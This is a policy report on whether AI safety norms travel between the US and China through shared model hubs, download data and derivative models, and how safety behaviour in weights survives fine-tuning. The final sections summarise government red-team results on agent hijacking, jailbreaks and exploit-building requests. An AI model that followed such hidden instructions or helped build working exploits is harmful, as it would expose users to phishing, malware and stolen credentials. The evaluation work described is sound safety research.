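# Shared AI research platforms as a route for safety norms between the United States and China

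## What the shared platforms are and what would count as spreading a norm

Shared AI research platforms are the websites, archives, conferences and public rankings where AI developers publish their work and use other people's. The United States and China produce most of the world's advanced AI, and their governments treat each other as rivals in the field. Developers in both countries still upload models to the same sites, post papers to the same archive and compete in the same rankings. Some researchers hope that safety habits will spread between the countries along with the models, despite the rivalry. A safety norm is a practice, testing standard or default that is meant to reduce harm from AI and that developers follow without a foreign state forcing them to. People can use a platform for years without adopting any norms from it, and use is much easier to count than adoption.

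### Who runs the platforms

A model hub is a website that stores AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The best known is Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded in 2016 (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it now holds more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) identify the company as a Delaware corporation, place disputes under New York law, and require users to obey American export-control and sanctions law.

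Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia still aims to close the deal in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep supporting open models "from every model builder", which matters a good deal to Chinese laboratories.

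China's largest hub is ModelScope. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, started it in November 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. ModelScope operates under Chinese law. Its own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives figures of over 170,000 models and 25 million users, and describes the platform as neutral and non-profit. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's own Qwen team all publish on both ModelScope and Hugging Face, so the two hubs have many models in common.

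Developers share software on code hosts, as they share models on hubs. GitHub, the largest code host, belongs to Microsoft and is based in San Francisco. Its users must comply with American trade controls, according to GitHub's guidance, which does not list China among the sanctioned territories. The Chinese alternative is Gitee, run by Open Source China. China's industry ministry chose Gitee in 2020 to build an independent host for Chinese code, according to the South China Morning Post's *China pins its hopes on Gitee*. In 2022 Gitee temporarily took its public projects offline and began reviewing each one by hand, the newspaper reported in *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code*.

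Preprint servers carry papers before peer review. The most important for AI is arXiv, which now receives about 24,000 new papers a month. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 at the Los Alamos laboratory, and in July 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent non-profit, also a Delaware corporation. Conferences add peer review and give researchers a chance to meet. NeurIPS, among the most prestigious in machine learning, meets in Sydney from 6 to 12 December 2026, but an American foundation organises it, and it has already had one dispute because of US sanctions.

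The last kind of platform is the public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. American groups run many of those watched internationally, including the testing firm Artificial Analysis and LMArena, where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on both and compares K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 entered LMArena's leaderboard for website building in first place. A Chinese company that competes there has accepted a scoring rule from abroad, but that rule measures skill at building websites, not safety.

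The platforms are therefore shared unevenly. Most of those with worldwide reach are American, Chinese developers use them, and China keeps domestic versions as backups.

### Open weights, derivative models and model cards

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer who publishes them has released an open-weights model, which others can run and change on their own machines. Developers usually keep some of the training data or code private. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines "open source". An outsider can therefore test how an open-weights model behaves without learning what its developer did to make it behave that way.

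A derivative model is one made by further training, compressing or converting a published model. Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a perpetual right to build on it, subject to whatever licence the uploader attaches. A company in Ohio can start from weights trained in Hangzhou without ever contacting the people who trained them.

A model card is a page published with a model that describes the model's uses, limits and test results. Hugging Face strongly promotes these cards and often requires them, according to the survey *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025). Earlier research reviewed in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) found many unclear or incomplete cards, as well as missing or mismatched licences. A card without safety results is hard to interpret, because the developer may have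 run no tests or may have run them without reporting the results.

### Practices, testing standards and defaults

A practice is something developers do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Practices take staff time and can delay a launch. They are also hard to observe from outside, because a laboratory can leave its tests unpublished or publish reassurances based on very little testing.

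A testing standard is an agreed way of scoring. Two laboratories may both test whether their models help with cyberattacks, but their scores can't be compared if each wrote its own questions and decided for itself what counted as help. A shared benchmark would let a third party compare them. A company might run a safety benchmark for reasons other than safety, such as because its competitors' model cards report a score and omitting one would look bad.

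A default is the setting or format that people get unless they choose another. The standard example is the file format for weights. Files in some older formats can run hidden code on the computer that opens them, while safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only the numbers and a description of them. The people who maintain common tools have great influence over defaults. Eric Hartford, who made an open-weight model named Dolphin, told Forlini that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, is "the gatekeeper for model releases". If a library uses the safe format by default, millions of users get it without thinking about file security.

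### From contact to transfer

Transfer happens when a safety norm that began on one side is taken up and kept on the other because of contact through a platform. It needs four steps:

1. Developers on the other side can reach the platform.
2. They see the norm there.
3. They adopt it in their own work.
4. They keep it when it costs them something.

Suppose American laboratories began printing on every model card a score for how readily the model helps with a cyberattack. For the norm to spread to China, an engineer there would have to get access to the cards, notice the scores and run the same test on their company's next model. No one would know whether the norm had taken hold until a model scored badly two days before launch and the company had to decide whether to delay.

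Access to a platform is a matter of degree. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two researchers writing in The Wire China in 2026, note that China bans Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models make up a large share of its downloads. The ban clearly hasn't ended contact, at least for companies that want foreign users. But a download shows only that someone reached the site, not that they read the model card, let alone changed how they test.

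Defaults complicate the sequence because a user can adopt one without noticing it. Defaults can therefore spread quickly, but their adoption is weak evidence that a norm has spread. Safetensors files also load fast, so a laboratory gives up nothing by using them and may do so without caring much about security. Better evidence would come from a laboratory that kept following a Hugging Face convention on a site Hugging Face does not control, such as ModelScope, even though doing so was inconvenient.

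Norms could spread in either direction through the four steps. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), companies release weights openly mainly to win adoption, and with it more influence over standards and norms in the field. The paper's examples include DeepSeek and Qwen as well as Meta's Llama. The Diplomat's *Is China Building the Future of AI Governance Through Open Source Modeling* (2025) attributes a similar ambition to the Chinese state, which courts smaller AI powers with open models and the language of inclusion. An American start-up that builds on Qwen could pick up Chinese habits as easily as a Chinese start-up that builds on Llama could pick up American ones.

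### Other reasons for similar behaviour

Developers in two countries can behave alike without having learned from each other. One reason is domestic law. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank with government ties evaluated 15 leading Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks, as Loke and Casper report in The Wire China. If Chinese companies now start publishing security tests, pressure from their own government may fully explain it. A third jurisdiction's law can have the same effect. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell into Europe, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) takes a first look at its impact on Hugging Face. An American model card and a Chinese one might resemble each other because both were written with the Act in mind.

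The need to reassure customers also gives companies in both countries a reason for caution. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent in North America and 18 percent in Greater China named security, privacy or compliance among the challenges of using open models. Competition can make companies alike in ways unrelated to caution. Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until the success of open rivals pushed the company to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. In August OpenAI published open weights for the first time in almost six years. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that describes OpenAI's release as a direct response to Chinese competition. The Stanford researchers think DeepSeek's success probably played a pivotal part in "expanding the willingness to accept the risks" of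 open release. If they are right, a greater tolerance for risk spread from China to the United States.

Similar safety practices in the two countries may also be independent inventions. Laboratories that face the same problem often find the same fix, and any company whose chatbot gives out dangerous instructions will eventually think of filtering them. Influence can also spread by routes other than the shared platforms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founders clearly had those foreign institutes in mind, but they most likely knew of them through diplomacy and the press, and would have known of them without Hugging Face.

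Timing helps to tell these explanations apart, since a law cannot have caused a norm that appeared before it. Shared arbitrary details also help. Two laboratories could each decide to test whether their models help with bioweapons, but they would be unlikely to write the same questions in the same order by chance. The most persuasive evidence would come from comparing developers who use a platform heavily with similar developers who do not, which is difficult when nearly everyone in the field uses the same few sites.

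Forced compliance is also different from adopting a norm. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that Washington bar distributors such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that have not passed American safety certification. That might well make the models safer, but a Chinese laboratory that complied to avoid removal would be obeying a foreign state. Its compliance would count as a safety norm only if it kept testing after the requirement ended.

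### The hopeful and the sceptical positions

The hopeful view starts from the fact that anyone can check an open-weights model. Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can evaluate such a model against a standard without trusting its maker, which is rare between rivals. They also say that both governments want open models to flourish and would suffer from a public disaster involving one, and they propose starting with a technical working group. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* adds that research cooperation needs no treaty or state budget, whereas climate cooperation depended on leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew support in his first term. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) makes the more general argument that rivals sometimes cooperate on strategic technology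 because neither can manage its risks alone. Dai and colleagues, who are promoting a hub, go furthest and call open source the optimal way to raise safety standards across the industry.

Sceptics point out that the openness that lets people inspect a model also lets them strip its safeguards. Loke and Casper themselves concede that people with small computing budgets can push open models towards harm in biology and hacking. The Stanford researchers found some evidence that Chinese developers pay less attention to safety than American ones, and The Decoder cites tests by CAISI, the US government body that evaluates AI models, in which DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times more vulnerable to attack than comparable American models. *The AI Kill Switch*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns American companies that Chinese licences bring political and legal risks, and a government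 that distrusts the other side's models may use safety standards as a trade weapon. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the second Trump administration has also dropped the effort to win worldwide commitments on responsible AI, though the safety of the most advanced models remains a possible area for cooperation.

Much of this disagreement is about whether inspecting a rival's model changes how developers build their own. The hopeful writers make a good case that inspection is possible, which would let developers see a norm. The sceptics mostly doubt that developers would then change how they build.

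### Military systems

Classified military systems are not on these platforms. GitHub did not design its public site to hold data covered by the main American arms-export rules, and the site cannot restrict a project by country. The route therefore reaches civilian models, including dual-use ones that can also serve military or criminal ends, such as a coding assistant that is good at finding security holes. Autonomous weapons are a matter for governments. According to The Wire China, American media reported them as a separate topic from the misuse of open-source tools at the 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Armed forces can download open weights, but the hub does not record what they do with them afterwards.

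## Who uploads, downloads and builds on shared model hubs

Hugging Face publishes a download count for every model it stores, and most claims about which country leads in open AI rest on those counts. By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and American companies now often build on Chinese weights. The counts are rough, though, and China's share of downloads ranges from 6 to 56 percent depending on how one adds them up.

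### What counts as a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the part of Hugging Face that serves model files, whether it comes from a person clicking a button or a script running unattended. Programmers often set up tests that run automatically whenever they change their code, and a test of AI software needs a model to load. vLLM, a program for running language models, fetches the tiny model OPT-125M for its tests, although hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). Automated tests inflate the download counts of small models the most, because small models take the fewest resources to load. Bots and repeated downloads add to the total.

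Download counts barely reflect some kinds of use. A company that copies a model to its own servers and runs it for a million customers may account for a single download. Cloud providers serve their customers from stored copies, and Hugging Face's count excludes downloads from ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but defend the counts because the other usage data they examined shows the same trends. This supports the trends better than it supports any exact percentage.

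Longpre and colleagues had better data from Hugging Face's internal logs, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models but 97.6 percent of the downloads. Their main analysis also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that few people would choose today. Without the age limit, models from before the chatbot era visibly dominated the results.

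### The ATOM Report

*The ATOM Report* grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's effort to attract more investment to open language models. A Chinese lead helps to make that case, which is a reason to look at the method closely. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. They assign each model to the United States, China or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released it. (Hugging Face's own small models count as European, although the company is a Delaware corporation.)

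By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. A year earlier the figures were 97 million, 177 million and 65 million. The Chinese models passed the American ones in late July 2025. Earlier, the French company Mistral had dominated after ChatGPT came out, until Meta's Llama 3 took the lead in 2024.

The Chinese lead comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. The other Chinese developers together have far fewer downloads than the Americans. Much of Qwen's lead comes from very small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as everything published by OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Automated tests inflate download counts most for small models like these.

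Until July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, and they filtered out suspicious spikes. From August 2025 they used their own daily records and did not filter them. China took the lead at almost the same time, so part of the widening gap may be noise that the earlier method would have removed. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the 428-million gap, especially since Chinese models gained just as sharply on other measures.

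Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric to compare models of different sizes fairly. It divides a model's downloads a set number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and the tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scores 4.8.

American models look much stronger on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored about 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2, which competes in a larger size class, never reached 1. But GLM-5, another Chinese model, reached 20 after a month, so American models don't dominate this measure. Still, developers have not lost interest in American models, although the raw totals might give that impression.

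### Why China's share is 6, 17, 41 or 56 percent

The three best-known attempts to measure China's share differ widely. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) puts it at 41 percent over the past year. daily.dev's summary, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent. Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1 percent for a year that partly overlaps with that period, and at 6.3 percent over the hub's whole history. Lambert and Brand don't state a share, but their totals imply about 56 percent.

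| Study | China's share | Period | Models | Whose downloads make up the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 6.3% | June 2020 to August 2025 | All kinds, under a year old when downloaded | All uploaders, including individuals |
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, created in that year | All uploaders, including individuals |
| Hugging Face, spring | 41% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Models on the hub | Probably only uploaders with a known country |
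| Lambert and Brand | about 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Chinese, American and European developers |

The jump from 6.3 to 17.1 percent is due to the dates covered. American companies, especially Google, Meta and OpenAI, dominated the hub in its early years, and Chinese laboratories became popular later.

The jump from 17.1 to 41 percent has more to do with the denominator. In the year that Longpre and colleagues studied, 33.8 percent of downloads went to models uploaded by individuals with no known affiliation, and another 23.8 percent to international or online groups. Many of these uploaders repackage other people's work. For example, lmstudio-community, which converts well-known models to run on home computers, was the most popular developer that year, with 16.4 percent of downloads. A copy of Qwen downloaded from there counts toward lmstudio-community's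 share instead of China's.

Without both groups, China has 17.1 of the remaining 42.4 points, or 40 percent, and the United States has 37 percent. These shares are very close to the 41 and 36.5 percent in the spring report. Hugging Face most likely left out uploaders without a country when it calculated the spring figures, because the report elsewhere attributes about half of all downloads to such uploaders, and adding half to 41 and 36.5 percent would exceed 100 percent.

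Lambert and Brand get an even higher share for China because they count only language models from known developers, which excludes the older American models for classifying text and images that still attract a lot of traffic. They also count every request, including repeated requests from the same user on the same day. They include downloads from as far back as 2023, which lowers China's share. Over the final year alone, that share is about 62 percent.

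The 56 percent figure is the best of these for comparing Chinese laboratories with their direct rivals. The 17.1 percent figure comes closer to describing what a typical visitor to Hugging Face downloads, although it doesn't count Chinese models that other people have repackaged.

### A few small models take most of the traffic

Hugging Face's summer report covers January to July 2026, when the hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models. Most of them sit unused. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5 percent of the models took 99.2 percent of all downloads. (The spring report credits the top 200 models with 49.6 percent of downloads, which appears to be a slip. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues that percentage belongs to 2,875 models, namely every model that ranked among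 the top 200 in at least one week.)

Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. The famous releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot have over 100 billion. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, more than Lambert and Brand counted in over two years for all the Chinese language models they track.

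Only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 with the most "likes" from users. None of the 25 most downloaded came out in 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. People give likes to new models when they read about them, while software keeps downloading old ones for years.

The most recent report on the hub is the fall edition of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, which Reynolds, Ghosh, Tousignant and colleagues (2026) published on 30 November. By then the hub held a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications in addition to its models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most of the models on the hub's popularity list come from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected over 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the platform.

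American developers did better in the autumn. Inkling-2-Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start of any Western model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was downloaded 2.44 million times and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million times. Chinese institutions also lead in some kinds of data. The two most downloaded robotics datasets of the preceding month came from the robot maker AgiBot and Peking University, with over 900,000 downloads each.

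### Who builds on whose models

Derivative models are better evidence than downloads of who relies on whom, because building on a model takes some work. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand used these tags to classify each month's new derivatives by starting model. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies that only change the file format. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Europe's fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent.

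Here, too, Alibaba accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share. Its Qwen models were the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. That share was unusually high because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but it had been at least 40 percent since the previous May. Developers build on DeepSeek's models much less than its fame suggests. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, by mid-2025 they had built about 6,000 models on DeepSeek's, 27,000 on Llama and 113,000 on Qwen.

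The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 151,448 in the summer, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 by the end of November. The increase is consistent with the 180 to 210 new derivatives a day that Constellation Research quotes from the summer report. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is over 300,000, but according to CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, it covers more than Hugging Face.

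Qwen's large lead in derivatives comes from adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its original weights and take little compute to make. Hugging Face's table of derivatives by organisation lists 134,553 for Qwen at an earlier date, of which 94,320 are adapters. Google was ahead in full fine-tunes, where developers retrain the model itself, with 32,433 to Qwen's 28,908.

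The summer report also found that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 started from a Chinese model. In five of those seven months, no American laboratory released an original open model with 130 billion parameters or more, while the largest Chinese release each month ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. The American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion.

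The report's category of models built on Chinese ones includes compressed copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips, so the 华尔街见闻 headline about American open models copying China's homework goes too far. The American chip maker AMD uploaded many converted versions of giant models in this period but no original of that size. Hugging Face observes that AMD does this largely to show off its chips. To convert a model, AMD doesn't need to know how the Chinese laboratory tested it.

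Apple's text-to-video model FastFrames-L, which is built on the Chinese model Wan2.1, ranked third on Hugging Face's trending list in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026). In the other direction, the Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. That version had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 24.7 million for DeepSeek's version built on Qwen, a Chinese model.

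People outside the two laboratories do much of the building. Volunteers have made most of the copies that run on ordinary computers, usually in a format called GGUF. Alibaba published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub. These copies are downloaded about 39.6 million times a month, so many people who run Qwen got it from someone other than Alibaba.

### Use through OpenRouter

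OpenRouter is a service through which developers send requests to many models. Its records are a closer measure of actual use than downloads, because they count the tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) that models process, whether or not the use is paid. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most-used open models of each month. Among these, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months, reaching 72.7 percent in January 2026.

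The figure covers only the top ten open models. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Llama model made the top ten. Shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent of the tokens a month later, despite having very few Hugging Face downloads. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users are a limited group and its figures favour models that have no paid service elsewhere.

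Closed models now face this competition too. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by the summer of 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, open or closed, all came from Chinese companies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Price is the obvious reason. 龙 cites an estimate from the bank UBS that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. According to 凤凰网, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at an average cost of $3.99 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41.

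### What ModelScope adds

None of these figures include what Chinese developers download from ModelScope. Hugging Face has about eighteen times as many models as ModelScope but, by the published totals, fewer users. Only about 426,000 of Hugging Face's models had reached 200 downloads by the summer. ModelScope must have many rarely used models too, but the two sets of active models may still be closer in size than the totals suggest, though far from equal.

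User accounts are a poor substitute for downloads, and estimating ModelScope's traffic would require comparable download counts. Fortune reported in August that Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads of its open models worldwide in six months, whereas the summer report credits Qwen with 2.045 billion on Hugging Face. If both figures are right, about a billion downloads took place elsewhere, most likely on ModelScope, Alibaba's own hub. This is a guess, because the two figures may cover different periods and sets of models. Fortune also compares the 3 billion with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, which are Hugging Face counts, so the comparison favors Alibaba if its total includes other hubs.

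### What usage shows about influence

The download shares in the table, where China leads, are based on the developer's country, not the downloader's. The spring report notes that people tend to use models from their own region most, so some of the Chinese total is presumably Chinese use of Chinese models, even though China blocks Hugging Face. The evidence that weights cross between the two countries comes from the examples of AMD, Apple, DeepSeek's use of Llama and the requests on OpenRouter. Together they make a good case that Chinese weights now reach American developers on a large scale, and that the main flow was from the United States to China as recently as 2024.

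Contact of this kind falls well short of spreading a safety norm, because someone has to notice the norm first and much of the traffic involves no one who could. Automated tests don't read documentation, and neither do most people who download a converted copy of a model from a volunteer, whose page may omit what the original developer wrote about risks. Coding agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, are also a growing part of the traffic. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网.

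People who deliberately choose a model may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Wire reports that after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, staff at the American company tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff instead finished the job on their own machines with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Nothing in the episode suggests that Hugging Face adopted a Chinese way of testing or restricting models.

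Keeping a norm is even harder when models quickly gain and lose popularity. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to the spring report. Llama was the most popular base for new derivatives in August 2024, with 44 percent, but its share had fallen to 11 percent eighteen months later. Any safety habit that developers followed only because they were using Llama would have lost most of its followers in that time. In contrast, developers who build on a model inherit the behaviour trained into its weights without having to notice or agree with it.

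## Safety behaviour that travels inside the model weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weights model gets its safety behaviours along with its abilities. The weights determine which requests the model refuses, which political subjects it avoids and how easily an outsider can trick it. Weights therefore seem to be the easiest way for one country's safety choices to reach the other, although derivative models keep only some of these behaviours.

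### How refusals get into the weights

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses anything. They then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and often on ratings of its own answers. The result is an instruct model, the kind people chat with.

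A model's developers decide what counts as a good answer. A company might want its model to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus more contagious, so its staff would write and grade thousands of answers by that rule. Training encodes the rule in the same weights that store what the model has learned about grammar and chemistry. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effect of the rule but no list of rules.

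This later training makes a large difference. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. The base model scored 17 points lower on refusing harmful requests and 35 points lower on refusing to help with cyberattacks. Alibaba's instruct models rarely produced unsafe answers, so when the company needed examples of them, it used a base model instead, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

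The weights hold only part of a company's safety measures. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, and can change them when a new risk appears. Hall (2026) explains in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the leading American companies rely on this kind of control. Published weights do not include these safeguards. Anyone who trains an open model further can also weaken the safeguards inside it, on purpose or by accident.

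### What derivative models keep

Han and Takahashi also measured how much safety behaviour survives in models that other people have adapted and uploaded to Hugging Face. They used an AI model to rate the documentation of about 1,300 derivatives, picked a varied set of the better documented ones by hand, and tested them on 15 public benchmarks with about 12,500 prompts in total. Their averages cover eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B family.

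The eight Llama models scored on average 4.9 points lower than the instruct original on safety and 4.8 points lower on cyber misuse. They include the base model, which never had the safety training, and without it the average losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points. Individual results varied widely, with Aegis-SFT-DPO losing 14 points on safety and Vikhr-Instruct gaining 6. A copy whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 2 points, which casts some doubt on how well the benchmarks measure refusals in such a small model.

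On average, the Qwen derivatives did not become less safe. Their scores got worse mainly because they refused more harmless requests. Four models is a small sample, though, and people who document their work may be more careful than most uploaders.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) covers adapters, the most common kind of Qwen derivative, and similar lightweight fine-tuning methods. These methods had no consistent effect on safety. Google's Gemma got worse in all 11 risk categories, Qwen changed in both directions, and Llama kept its safety behaviour best. But Llama's derivatives lost some safety in Han and Takahashi's audit, so a model's family is a poor guide to how safe it will be. Derivatives probably inherit most of the original's safety behaviour, but the exceptions are large enough that a careful user would have to test each one.

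### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The safety behaviour that Chinese weights pass on depends on what their developers trained into them. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese open models. Its best-known results came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

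The twelvefold gap that The Decoder cites is for agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email, website or other data that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The figure compares how often agents running on R1-0528 and on the American frontier models followed such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

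CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Both comparisons use R1-0528, which NIST describes as DeepSeek's most secure model.

CAISI chose the tests, and its assignment was political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the results by saying "American AI dominates". Some of the benchmarks are private, so DeepSeek can't rerun them. Still, it would be hard to turn a small difference into 94% against 8% just by picking the questions. The choice of jailbreak may matter more. If American companies had already trained their models against a common technique and DeepSeek hadn't, the test would exaggerate the American models'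 advantage against new techniques.

Three of the four American models in the comparison are closed, and NIST published only an average for the American side, which doesn't show how gpt-oss, the one open American model, did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of requests under jailbreaks, and it names gpt-oss among the models in the evaluation. If gpt-oss took the jailbreak test, it complied with at most 12 percent of the requests. In that case DeepSeek's poor result had more to do with its training than with its open weights.

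### Later Chinese models

Two of CAISI's later evaluations don't show whether Chinese models became safer, because neither included tests for hijacking or jailbreaks. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for its abilities and political censorship. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost, this time committing to its benchmarks beforehand so that it could not pick them by their results (CAISI, 2026).

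The best evidence of improvement comes from GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, placed in emails, calendar events and documents, worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

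However, GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how openly malicious the request was. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, with no stated criminal purpose. The model never refused, in conversations of up to 300 messages. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

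The American models in these safety tests ran with the safeguards that their companies add on the server, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any additions. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between using an American service and running a Chinese model on its own computers. But it is a poor measure of the safety behaviour trained into the weights, because the American scores include blocks made by the server safeguards.

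GLM-5.2 therefore looks much harder to misuse than R1-0528, but part of the difference may come from differences in the tests. The other Chinese open models in the 2026 tests appeared less robust than GLM-5.2, so Chinese developers did not all improve equally. Z.ai published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders can't tell which tests, if any, it was training against.

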